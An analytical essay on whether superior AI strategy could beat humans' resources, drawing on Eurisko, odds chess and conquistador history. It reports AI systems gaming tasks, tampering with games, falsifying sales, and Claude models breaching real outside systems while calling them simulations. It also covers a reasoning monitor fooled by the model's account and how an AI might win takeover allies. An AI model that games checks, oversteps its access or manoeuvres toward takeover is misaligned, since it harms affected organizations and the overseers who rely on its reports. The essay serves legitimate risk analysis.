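In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships and then fought the other players' fleets. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in many fields. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the game suited the program because fleet design decided most battles and there were far too many designs for anyone to search. A ship had about 50 features with around ten settings each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

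Lenat typed in 146 concepts, such as armor and missiles, and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that roughly this kind of fleet was the best possible. Eurisko made random changes to the fleet, threw out the illegal results and simulated battles between the new versions and the old ones.

After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules that could explain the win. If the winner had more ships and thicker armor, for example, either could have been the reason, so Eurisko checked both explanations against its records of past battles. If the records ruled out neither, it could simulate a battle between a fleet of many thinly armored ships and one of a few thickly armored ships. The rules that held up guided later changes, so the search gradually became less random. Johnson (1984), in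 *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

One rule Eurisko found was to choose a nearly extreme design rather than the most extreme one. It entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and the opponent with 15. Three exchanges later, the count was 46 to 1.

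Eurisko also found a tiny, very agile ship that hardly anything could hit, after a lifeboat happened to survive a simulated battle. This ship decided the 1981 final without firing. Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, it could leave the tiny ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs and restart the battle as often as necessary. The fleet could therefore refuse to fight, and the rules gave the opponent no way to force it to. After doing some calculations, the opponent surrendered.

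Eurisko did all this within the rules of Traveller, a closed set so large that the game's own designers did not know everything it allowed. For example, a hit on a crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat calls such finds loopholes and thinks they are of little use to real navies. He also thinks Eurisko's lack of common sense helped it, because human players copied designs that would work in real life.

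The program's share of the credit is uncertain. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleted rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone, although he credited the program with all the innovative designs. At least one other entrant, the 1981 runner-up, had designed a similar but less extreme fleet. Eurisko also practiced 10,000 battles before the tournament, which its opponents had no way to do. Some of its advantage probably came from that practice and would disappear in a conflict that nobody could simulate.

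The organizers responded by changing the rules. They banned repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly useless, and according to Johnson they announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but its general rules of thumb still worked. Its new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armor, and it won again. The organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournament if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

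The organizers failed to stop Eurisko by changing the rules, but succeeded by refusing to play. They could refuse because the tournament belonged to them and they would have lost little by canceling it, whereas a country under attack can't cancel the war.

Eurisko also produced a rule that exploited the program's scoring system. Eurisko gave every concept a score for its worth and recorded what had created it. Lenat noticed a new rule whose score kept rising. Johnson reports that the rule did nothing useful. It looked for the concepts with the highest scores and entered its own name as their creator.

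### Language models that tamper with the task

Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. Language models do it too, including when they are losing a game. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, reasoning models playing against a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it out.

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tried something similar with tic-tac-toe. He described a board to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1. The model played X and had the next move, but O threatened to complete two lines, so X could block only one and was bound to lose. He also described the files that stored the board, the rules and the opponent's program, and told the model it could edit them. The table shows how often each model proposed to edit a file under different instructions.

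| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be evil and aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a move that leads to a loss | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these edits changed the board, but some rewrote the rules or weakened the opponent. Under the last instruction, the models rarely edited anything and instead quit the game between 51 and 66 percent of the time.

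The prompt listed editing and quitting among six available actions, so the models did not have to think of them. The game existed only as a description, so nothing they proposed took effect. The experiment therefore measures how willing the models were to edit or quit the game when told they could. That willingness depended heavily on the instruction, and without one, every model made its losing move.

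*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) is a broader study with eight settings, five of which did not involve writing code. In one, a customer service model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and could improve its ratings by not sending it to angry customers. In another, a sales agent was $45,000 short of its quarterly target on the last day, with only one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It could reach the target by recording a colleague's sale as its own, or one that the customer's chief executive had not yet approved. In a third, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a better email assistant.

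All the leading models gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. These models are fairly old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

The study's evidence about what causes gaming will probably stay relevant for longer. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a checking program rewards a trick, the model learns the trick. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after this training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by other models trained this way. On average, gaming became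 about four times as common in coding tasks but only 1.4 times as common elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems.

Some of this increase reflects greater ability. In a data-entry task, models had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. Some untrained models never got far enough in the task to have the chance to do this. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes other research in which more capable models generally cheated more on versions of standard tests that were impossible to pass honestly.

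Developers can reduce gaming by letting a model skip tasks it cannot do. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any article they could not summarize, invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which still produced them 7 percent of the time. Telling models not to use a particular trick also helped, and nearly eliminated false sales. But the researchers point out that in practice developers would not know every trick in advance, so they could not forbid them all. This is another case of the problem of unawareness, because the developer has not thought of every move the model could make.

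Most of the tricks in these studies, though, are ones a dishonest employee would think of within minutes. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also reports that models that cheat more on tasks tend to give more made-up but plausible answers to impossible questions, which it presents as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff. A bluffing model may stop playing the game as intended simply because it can't do the task.

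### Security tests that reached the real world

More serious cases came to light in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Each model was taking a security test that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet.

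These incidents involved far more initiative than the tic-tac-toe experiment. No one had given the models a list of outside systems they might attack, and they worked by themselves for between 10 and 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that outside computers installed, and then got into a real security company's database. For the test, the models ran without their usual safeguards, which Anthropic says would have added a layer of defense.

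In the same incidents, models showed poor judgment about something very basic, whether their actions were confined to a test. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, then came to the implausible conclusion that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, it usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

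Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to identify the surroundings as real. So the model could read the signs correctly, but tended to read them in whatever way let it continue. Making the signs clearer hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

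If Claude Mythos 5 really believed that it was in a simulation, it had missed a change in something it took for granted, a weakness that the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 could not test. Humans might then be able to exploit a hostile AI's mistaken beliefs, for example by persuading it that a real attack on its computers was a drill. But "simulation" may have been only an excuse, and humans would gain much less from misleading an AI that would attack whether or not it thought the situation was real. Anthropic first reported that Claude seemed to believe what it wrote, but later decided that this claim was too strong. Its analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that the model was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

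Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors would have caught the incident. This is a problem for Barak and Edelman's suggestion that humans could use some AI systems to watch others, since a monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat that model's mistakes.

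All the models stayed focused on their assigned exercise, and none tried to hide its actions or work with other agents, so the incidents were not cases of an AI fighting humans for its own purposes. In a simulated copy of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote beforehand that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so it is uncertain how they would behave in a real one.

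### Original proofs and unoriginal metaphors

The best evidence that AI can be highly inventive comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials. For example, one such function takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns *x* + *y*² and *y*. The second result is already *y*, and subtracting its square from the first result gives *x*. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point, and here it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first.

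By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than eighty years, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. To check it, one only has to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the function sends to the same place.

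A second result overturned an assumption that many computer scientists had considered safe. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work must grow exponentially with *n* even for the best possible method. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the central method without human input.

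This supports Yudkowsky's warning against ruling things out in rich domains. It also supports Barak and Edelman's view that ideas are usually easier to check than to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In a war, though, humans might not see a good idea until the enemy used it.

A computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof line by line, but nobody can check a war plan this way. An AI working on mathematics can therefore generate thousands of bad ideas and lose only computing time. In the search model, this corresponds to perfect judgment of its own ideas (*r* = 1). Eurisko had nearly the same advantage because its simulator used the tournament's actual rules.

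Where no such check exists, language models have been much less original. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models of widely varying sizes, from different companies, to write a metaphor about time 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

People asked for a metaphor about time would probably mention rivers often too, and nobody told the models that an unusual answer would be worth more. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the result suggests that even using many different models adds less variety than the number of answers implies. The models that produced the mathematical results could presumably discard obvious ideas because a check showed that those ideas failed.

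If different companies' models tend to have the same ideas, human defenders could ask their own AI how it would attack them and prepare for its most common answers. An attacker that knew this could pick an uncommon attack, but it would have to pass over the ideas it rated most highly.

### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has compared human and machine ideas in a setting closer to war. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software and military staff worked on the same imaginary battle problems and produced "courses of action", plans for who should do what, with which weapons or aircraft, and when.

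The second experiment, in 2025, mainly showed the machines' speed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that they made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a general's estimate that the AI was about 400 times faster than human staff, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the times as 10 seconds for the AI and 16 minutes for the humans, a ratio of about 100.

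Some of these plans would not have worked, such as those that proposed infrared-guided weapons when the sky was cloudy. The Air Force says that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That means more than two-thirds of the bad plans were bad for the same reason. Human staff make mistakes too, but many officers are unlikely to all make the same one at once.

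In the third experiment, in September 2025, the AI systems also produced better plans than the humans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

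Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and given them to people who mostly knew Air Force operations. One participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the humans forgot or misremembered parts of them under time pressure. The company behind the best tool had rewritten the briefing so its software could read it easily.

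The scoring has other weaknesses. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the best human team might have scored well above 48 percent. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans were machine-made. The organizers simulated the weather by announcing closed airfields and delays during the exercise, so the 97 percent figure does not show that the tools had learned to check for clouds.

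A commander may need only one viable plan. At 19 minutes each, a human team can produce three plans in an hour. If each has a 48 percent chance of being viable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 percent. The commander still has to recognize which one it is, and three plans by the same tired team are unlikely to be independent. Even so, the machine's lead is smaller than the gap between 97 and 48 percent when there is an hour to plan, though in two minutes the human team can't produce even one plan.

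The trials are much weaker evidence about inventiveness. Both humans and machines worked from spreadsheets that listed the available missiles and jammers, with each one's chance of defeating a given target. They combined known moves under time pressure, which suited the machines' speed and memory. Neither was expected to propose bringing in a new ally or refusing the battle.

Judging plans by whether they look tactically valid may penalize the most original ones. Before Eurisko's fleets won, experienced Traveller players jeered at them for having almost no large weapons in 1981 and, in 1982, no armor either. A panel of those players would probably have rated both fleets unviable.

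## Whether numbers and resources make up for less skill

Eurisko beat players who had the same trillion credits to spend. A conflict between humans and an AI would probably start much less evenly, since humans own nearly all the world's factories, weapons and land. Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective that such an advantage would be decisive. He thinks intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because predictions get less precise, while numbers, positions and resources count for more.

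In his chess example, even a superintelligence loses to an ordinary player if it starts with only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a fast computer game about building bases and armies, he expects that a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late would probably lose consistently to great human players. He compares taking over the real world to a game of StarCraft in which the AI has a single worker and human bases cover the rest of the map. He says that no strategy reliably wins that game, and that an agent that can't predict next week's weather has no hope of finding one.

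A reader replied that a plan that works under any conditions doesn't require predicting them. Hoel also assumes that the AI acts alone, which is a large assumption because an AI might copy itself or recruit people.

### Whether larger games widen the gap

Yudkowsky's idea of rich domains suggests the opposite of Hoel's claim, since a larger game gives the stronger player more to find. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) discusses a way to measure this by a game's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 percent of the time. Each link is worth about 70 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score.

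| Game | Depth (at least) |
|---|---|
| Go, full board | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 14 |
| Shogi | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| *Magic: The Gathering* | 3 |
| Poker | 1 |

Go is much deeper on the full board than on the small one, although the small-board figure comes from computers playing very fast games. Chinese dark chess, in which the pieces start face down, gives a cleaner comparison. When Cauwet and colleagues doubled the board, the gap between the weakest and strongest settings of the same program grew from 271 to 324 Elo points. They acknowledge that the measure depends on which players are included, and that it would rate even a contest over who was born first as extremely deep.

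The bottom of the table gives Hoel some support. *Magic* is an extremely complicated game, yet its chain of players is very short, probably because luck plays a large part in it, as it does in war.

But luck matters less over a long series of rounds, where even a small advantage in each round usually decides the overall result. Hoel's claim is therefore more plausible for a war decided by one battle than for a long struggle in which neither side can be defeated early.

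Depth describes the range of players in a game, not how far the best machine is ahead of the best human. In Go, handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game begins, give some idea of that gap. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two stones, a handicap that Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly equal to one extra move at the start. According to Live in the Future, Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Another player, Yoonyoung, lost every game she played against KataGo with three stones, according to the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*

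Two stones is a surprisingly small gap for such a deep game. A participant in another forum thread, *Code Name*, recalls that before AlphaGo, some professionals claimed they would always beat God with three or perhaps four stones. But KataGo may not be making full use of its advantage. It learned handicap play against itself, so it hasn't learned which mistakes humans in particular tend to make.

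Superhuman chess also produced fewer new ideas than one might expect. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Human players mainly learned from it to advance the pawn on the h-file slightly more often and to sacrifice pawns more readily to restrict an opponent. Yet the post's author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the world's grandmasters won one, even if they all worked together and had a day for each move.

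A machine can therefore be far stronger than humans mostly by doing familiar things more accurately. The post says Go looks different, and a commenter argues that surprises seem to increase from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go. Three games are weak evidence of a trend, but it is the trend Yudkowsky's account predicts.

A weaker side may also win because its strategy happens to beat a stronger opponent's particular style, as the amateur who trapped KataGo did. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) analyzes nine games and finds that strategies differ in overall strength but also form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

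### Playing chess without a queen

In chess, a stronger player can offset a difference in skill by giving material odds, which means starting without some pieces. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses material odds to test whether resources can beat intelligence. Titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100 and that of his opponent, Stockfish 14, at 3549. By the Elo formula, he should win about one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

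When Stockfish started without its queen, he won about 90 percent of the time. He avoided serious blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points against 30 by the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, an advantage of 30 percent. If both sides traded all their knights and bishops, his advantage would grow to 50 percent, with 27 points against 18, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

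He won about half his games when Stockfish lacked both bishops. When it lacked only a rook, he lost about 20 in a row before drawing one, and needed some 30 more games to get a win. When it lacked a knight, he lost every game.

The AI safety communicator Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that the details hardly matter because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win. He thinks an AI that humans discovered early could face a far larger disadvantage, with all the world's armies against it.

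He also quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and longtime developer of chess programs, who says the value of a handicap depends on the players. An extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. Extra resources likewise add little for a side that doesn't know how to use them.

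### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for the experiment because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. When it is a queen down, every move loses against good replies, so it has little basis for preferring one that is hard to answer. In a forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman gives the example of a player in a lost position who can either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate that begins with a sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play, but allowing the checkmate is better because even a grandmaster might miss it.

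Volunteers have built programs that play this way from Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, a free program based on AlphaZero's design. They first used a setting called Contempt, which makes the program choose moves suited to a weaker opponent. This had some success, but Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse as more pieces were missing. The network had learned from games that began with all the pieces, and it sometimes evaluated a position as though its missing bishops were still on the board.

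The volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically played between a Leela network and networks that imitate human players. The odds network always plays the side with the missing pieces, so it learns how to play at a disadvantage and how a human is likely to reply.

The remaining problem was that searching longer could make the program play worse, because it found the correct reply to each of its traps and stopped setting them. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by treating the two players differently. The program searches for its own best move as usual, but for the opponent's moves it searches briefly and then freezes the resulting mixture of good and bad replies. Further searching goes into exploiting the opponent's likely mistakes instead of correcting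 them. The table shows how often each method won against the same opponent with a queen missing.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against humans online, the method added about 150 Elo points, enough to raise Leela's expected share of the points in an otherwise even match from 50 to 70 percent.

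This way of playing has a drawback. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that in rock-paper-scissors, playing paper every time beats an opponent who always plays rock but can lose to one who plays scissors. Leela will retreat a knight to avoid a trade even when this makes its position objectively worse. A player as strong as Leela would probably punish the retreat, but a human usually can't.

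### How much material a human needs

The odds versions of Leela have beaten many players whom Stockfish probably could not have beaten with the same handicap. The table gives some of their results, and the number after the plus sign is the seconds added per move.

| When | Missing piece | Human opponents | Time for the humans | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14, 2, 2 |
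| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | Long games | 1, 5, 2 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8, 1, 0 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7, 5, 2 |
| From February 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 |
| November 2025 | Rook | Club players to international masters | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the Lenderman match, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gives the Benjamin and Caruana scores. Caruana was ranked second in the world when he played. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura, who had already lost a blitz match 14–2 at knight odds, was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help him more.

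The strictest test at rook odds took place on November 29, 2025. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that strong players competed in person at a chess club for prize money, which made cheating difficult. Leela's opponents at rook odds had an average rating of 2166, and its performance rating was 2321. It played blitz on Kaufman's home computer, up to a dozen games at a time. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy by Lichess's measure. Many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their strength, so 2321 may be too low.

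In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed even after Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, succeeded, scoring 20–14 after a losing first day. In March, Kaufman announced a similar challenge in which Leela plays without its knights and there are no extra seconds.

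These results seriously weaken titotal's example. In late 2024 the Lc0 project estimated the rating of its queen-odds version at 2000 to 2700, depending on how fast the games were. With his Lichess rating of 1600 for moderately fast games, titotal would expect to score about 9 percent against an opponent rated 2000. He won 90 percent of his games against Stockfish when it also played without its queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* made a similar mistake in estimating that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen.

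His broader point still holds, because for any chess program and any competent human, some handicap is large enough for the human to win. Lc0 estimates that each point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo points, so removing two rooks as well as the queen would lower Leela's rating by more than 600 points. But the Leela project showed that people can greatly underestimate how large the handicap has to be, especially if they judge by a program that wasn't built to play with one.

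Time was also a valuable resource. Long games improved the humans' play by about 600 Elo points over blitz, according to Lc0's estimates. At 70 points per pawn, that is worth nearly as much as a queen. If open-ended conflict is at all similar, humans would gain a lot from anything that slowed it down, and an AI that thinks much faster than they do would try to keep it fast.

Humans can also exploit Leela's style. A forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082 played 14 blitz games against it at rook odds, drawing five and losing nine. He got at least three of the draws by locking the pawns together and moving his king or a knight back and forth until the position repeated. Like keeping a fleet in port, this avoids a fight, and it works if a draw is good enough.

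### What a handicap in chess leaves out

Chess at odds is still a closed game, in which Leela can't use the opponent's pieces and the humans can't cut its power. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favor the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but he notes that intelligence is little help against a missile heading for a server farm at 800 kilometers an hour.

A reader of Hoel's essay objected that an AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so humans would not get to fight it early, when their advantage was greatest. The reader also pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often get extra resources at the highest difficulty levels, yet people reliably beat them. Those opponents are usually simple programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about a strong AI. But it counts against Hoel's view that resources soon overwhelm intelligence in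 complex games.

Odds chess differs from war most in how much practice it allows. Leela's networks trained on hundreds of thousands of odds games, and by December 2025 the odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess. The volunteers could also adjust the program after a bad result. Benjamin won the first two games of his match, but after the first day the volunteers let Leela search 50% more positions per move, and it slightly outscored him from then on. An AI could not practice for a war this way, so its model of how a government under attack makes mistakes would be untested, though it might learn a lot from history and from talking to millions of people.

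### Counting the copies

Hoel's comparison with a single StarCraft worker assumes that the AI would be outnumbered. Holden Karnofsky disputes this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have enough to run many copies. Karnofsky uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that, if such a system arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

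The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year. If training takes a thousand times less computing and a copy needs as much as before, it could run only about 317,000 copies for a year. That would match the workforce of a very large company but would not rival humanity. The number could then grow if the copies earned money to rent more computers or found ways to run on less computing, as Cold Takes expects.

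A copy is also not equivalent to a soldier, since at first it would depend on people for power and repairs. And humans would have AI systems on their side. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if those systems were willing to cooperate with the hostile ones. The balance of numbers depends more on whether they would be willing than on the exact count.

Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than billions of people, but people have the advantage of being different from one another. In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a well-known argument for the value of such differences. In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest number on a ring, each with its own rule for how far ahead to check. The best individual solvers tend to have similar rules and get stuck in the same places. Members of a randomly chosen group get stuck in different places, so one can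 often help another move on, and the group does better than a group of the best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem based on this model is nearly trivial. In the theorem, the group of best solvers effectively consists of clones of a single solver, who have nothing to add to one another. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to a committee of human experts, who are never clones, but the theorem might apply to copies of an AI, which could be.

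In the search model used earlier for rule changes, suppose 300 million copies of the AI have one idea each, and the values of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.75. The best of these ideas would on average be no better than the best of about 400 independent ideas with the same average quality and spread. Humanity could easily supply 400 people who think differently, but their ideas would overlap too, and someone would have to find the good one among the rest.

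However, Hong and Page's result also requires that someone in the group can improve on any answer that isn't the best, and that everyone recognizes an improvement. If the bet about AlphaZero and the grandmasters is sound, chess doesn't meet the first requirement, because all the human experts together would still miss moves that the machine finds. Different models' answers also tend to be similar, so an AI could not get much variety just by adding other companies' systems.

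### Small armies with many allies

The side with more people at the start of a conflict may also lose that advantage before the end. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force can take over a large part of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in a little over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

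Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Steel armor didn't make the Spaniards invulnerable, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He attributes the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic skill. By analogy, an AI that was somewhat better than its opponents at fighting and making alliances would not need microscopic robots or any other miraculous weapon to win.

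The usual objection is that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox killed many people during the war in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign supports him, since it involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso only wanted to hold ports, which is a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

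Local allies are a more serious problem for the analogy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so his own men made up roughly 1 percent of the army. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a reader of a later talk by Kokotajlo cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on this point. Many of the peoples of Mexico were enemies, and they sought allies against one another, especially against the strongest local power. On this view, the small Spanish force joined one side of a war between large native armies, rather than defeating a huge population itself, and later took the credit and most of the power.

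Kokotajlo largely agrees and centers his argument on this point. In the talk, he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. An AI could do the same by advising one human faction against another until the faction it advised could not do without it. Hoel's lone agent would then have much of humanity's resources on its side, and the comparison with a single StarCraft worker would no longer apply.

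The conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence. Nothing suggests that Cortés was cleverer than the Aztec emperor, and Kokotajlo himself thinks the Spaniards' main advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Incas had never dealt with Europeans. An AI would have no experience of taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but his three cases can't show that.

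Some expeditions to the Americas failed. Kokotajlo guesses that perhaps a dozen wandered around, found little and starved, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. An AI that failed on its first attempt might not get a second.

Humans today can read about what happened to the Spaniards' allies. The Spanish eventually broke their treaties and ruled the whole region. But for a long time they treated the Tlaxcalans, who had sheltered Cortés after his worst defeat, better than neighboring peoples. A government losing a war to a human rival might find it hard to refuse a similar alliance with an AI.

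## Who can carry out a new idea: tacit knowledge and physical access

Cortés arrived in Mexico with soldiers, horses and cannons, but an AI might begin a conflict with little more than the ability to send messages. It could still think of a new move, but it would also have to judge whether the move would work and then carry it out. For example, an army that crosses a river on barn doors has to realize that doors can serve as rafts, estimate whether they will hold armed men, and then collect the doors and tie them together.

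Current AI systems are better at coming up with ideas than at testing them or acting on them. People have the practical experience and laboratories for that work, and they control nearly all the world's machinery. An AI would have to learn the skills it lacked, find people to do the work, or choose a plan that needed neither.

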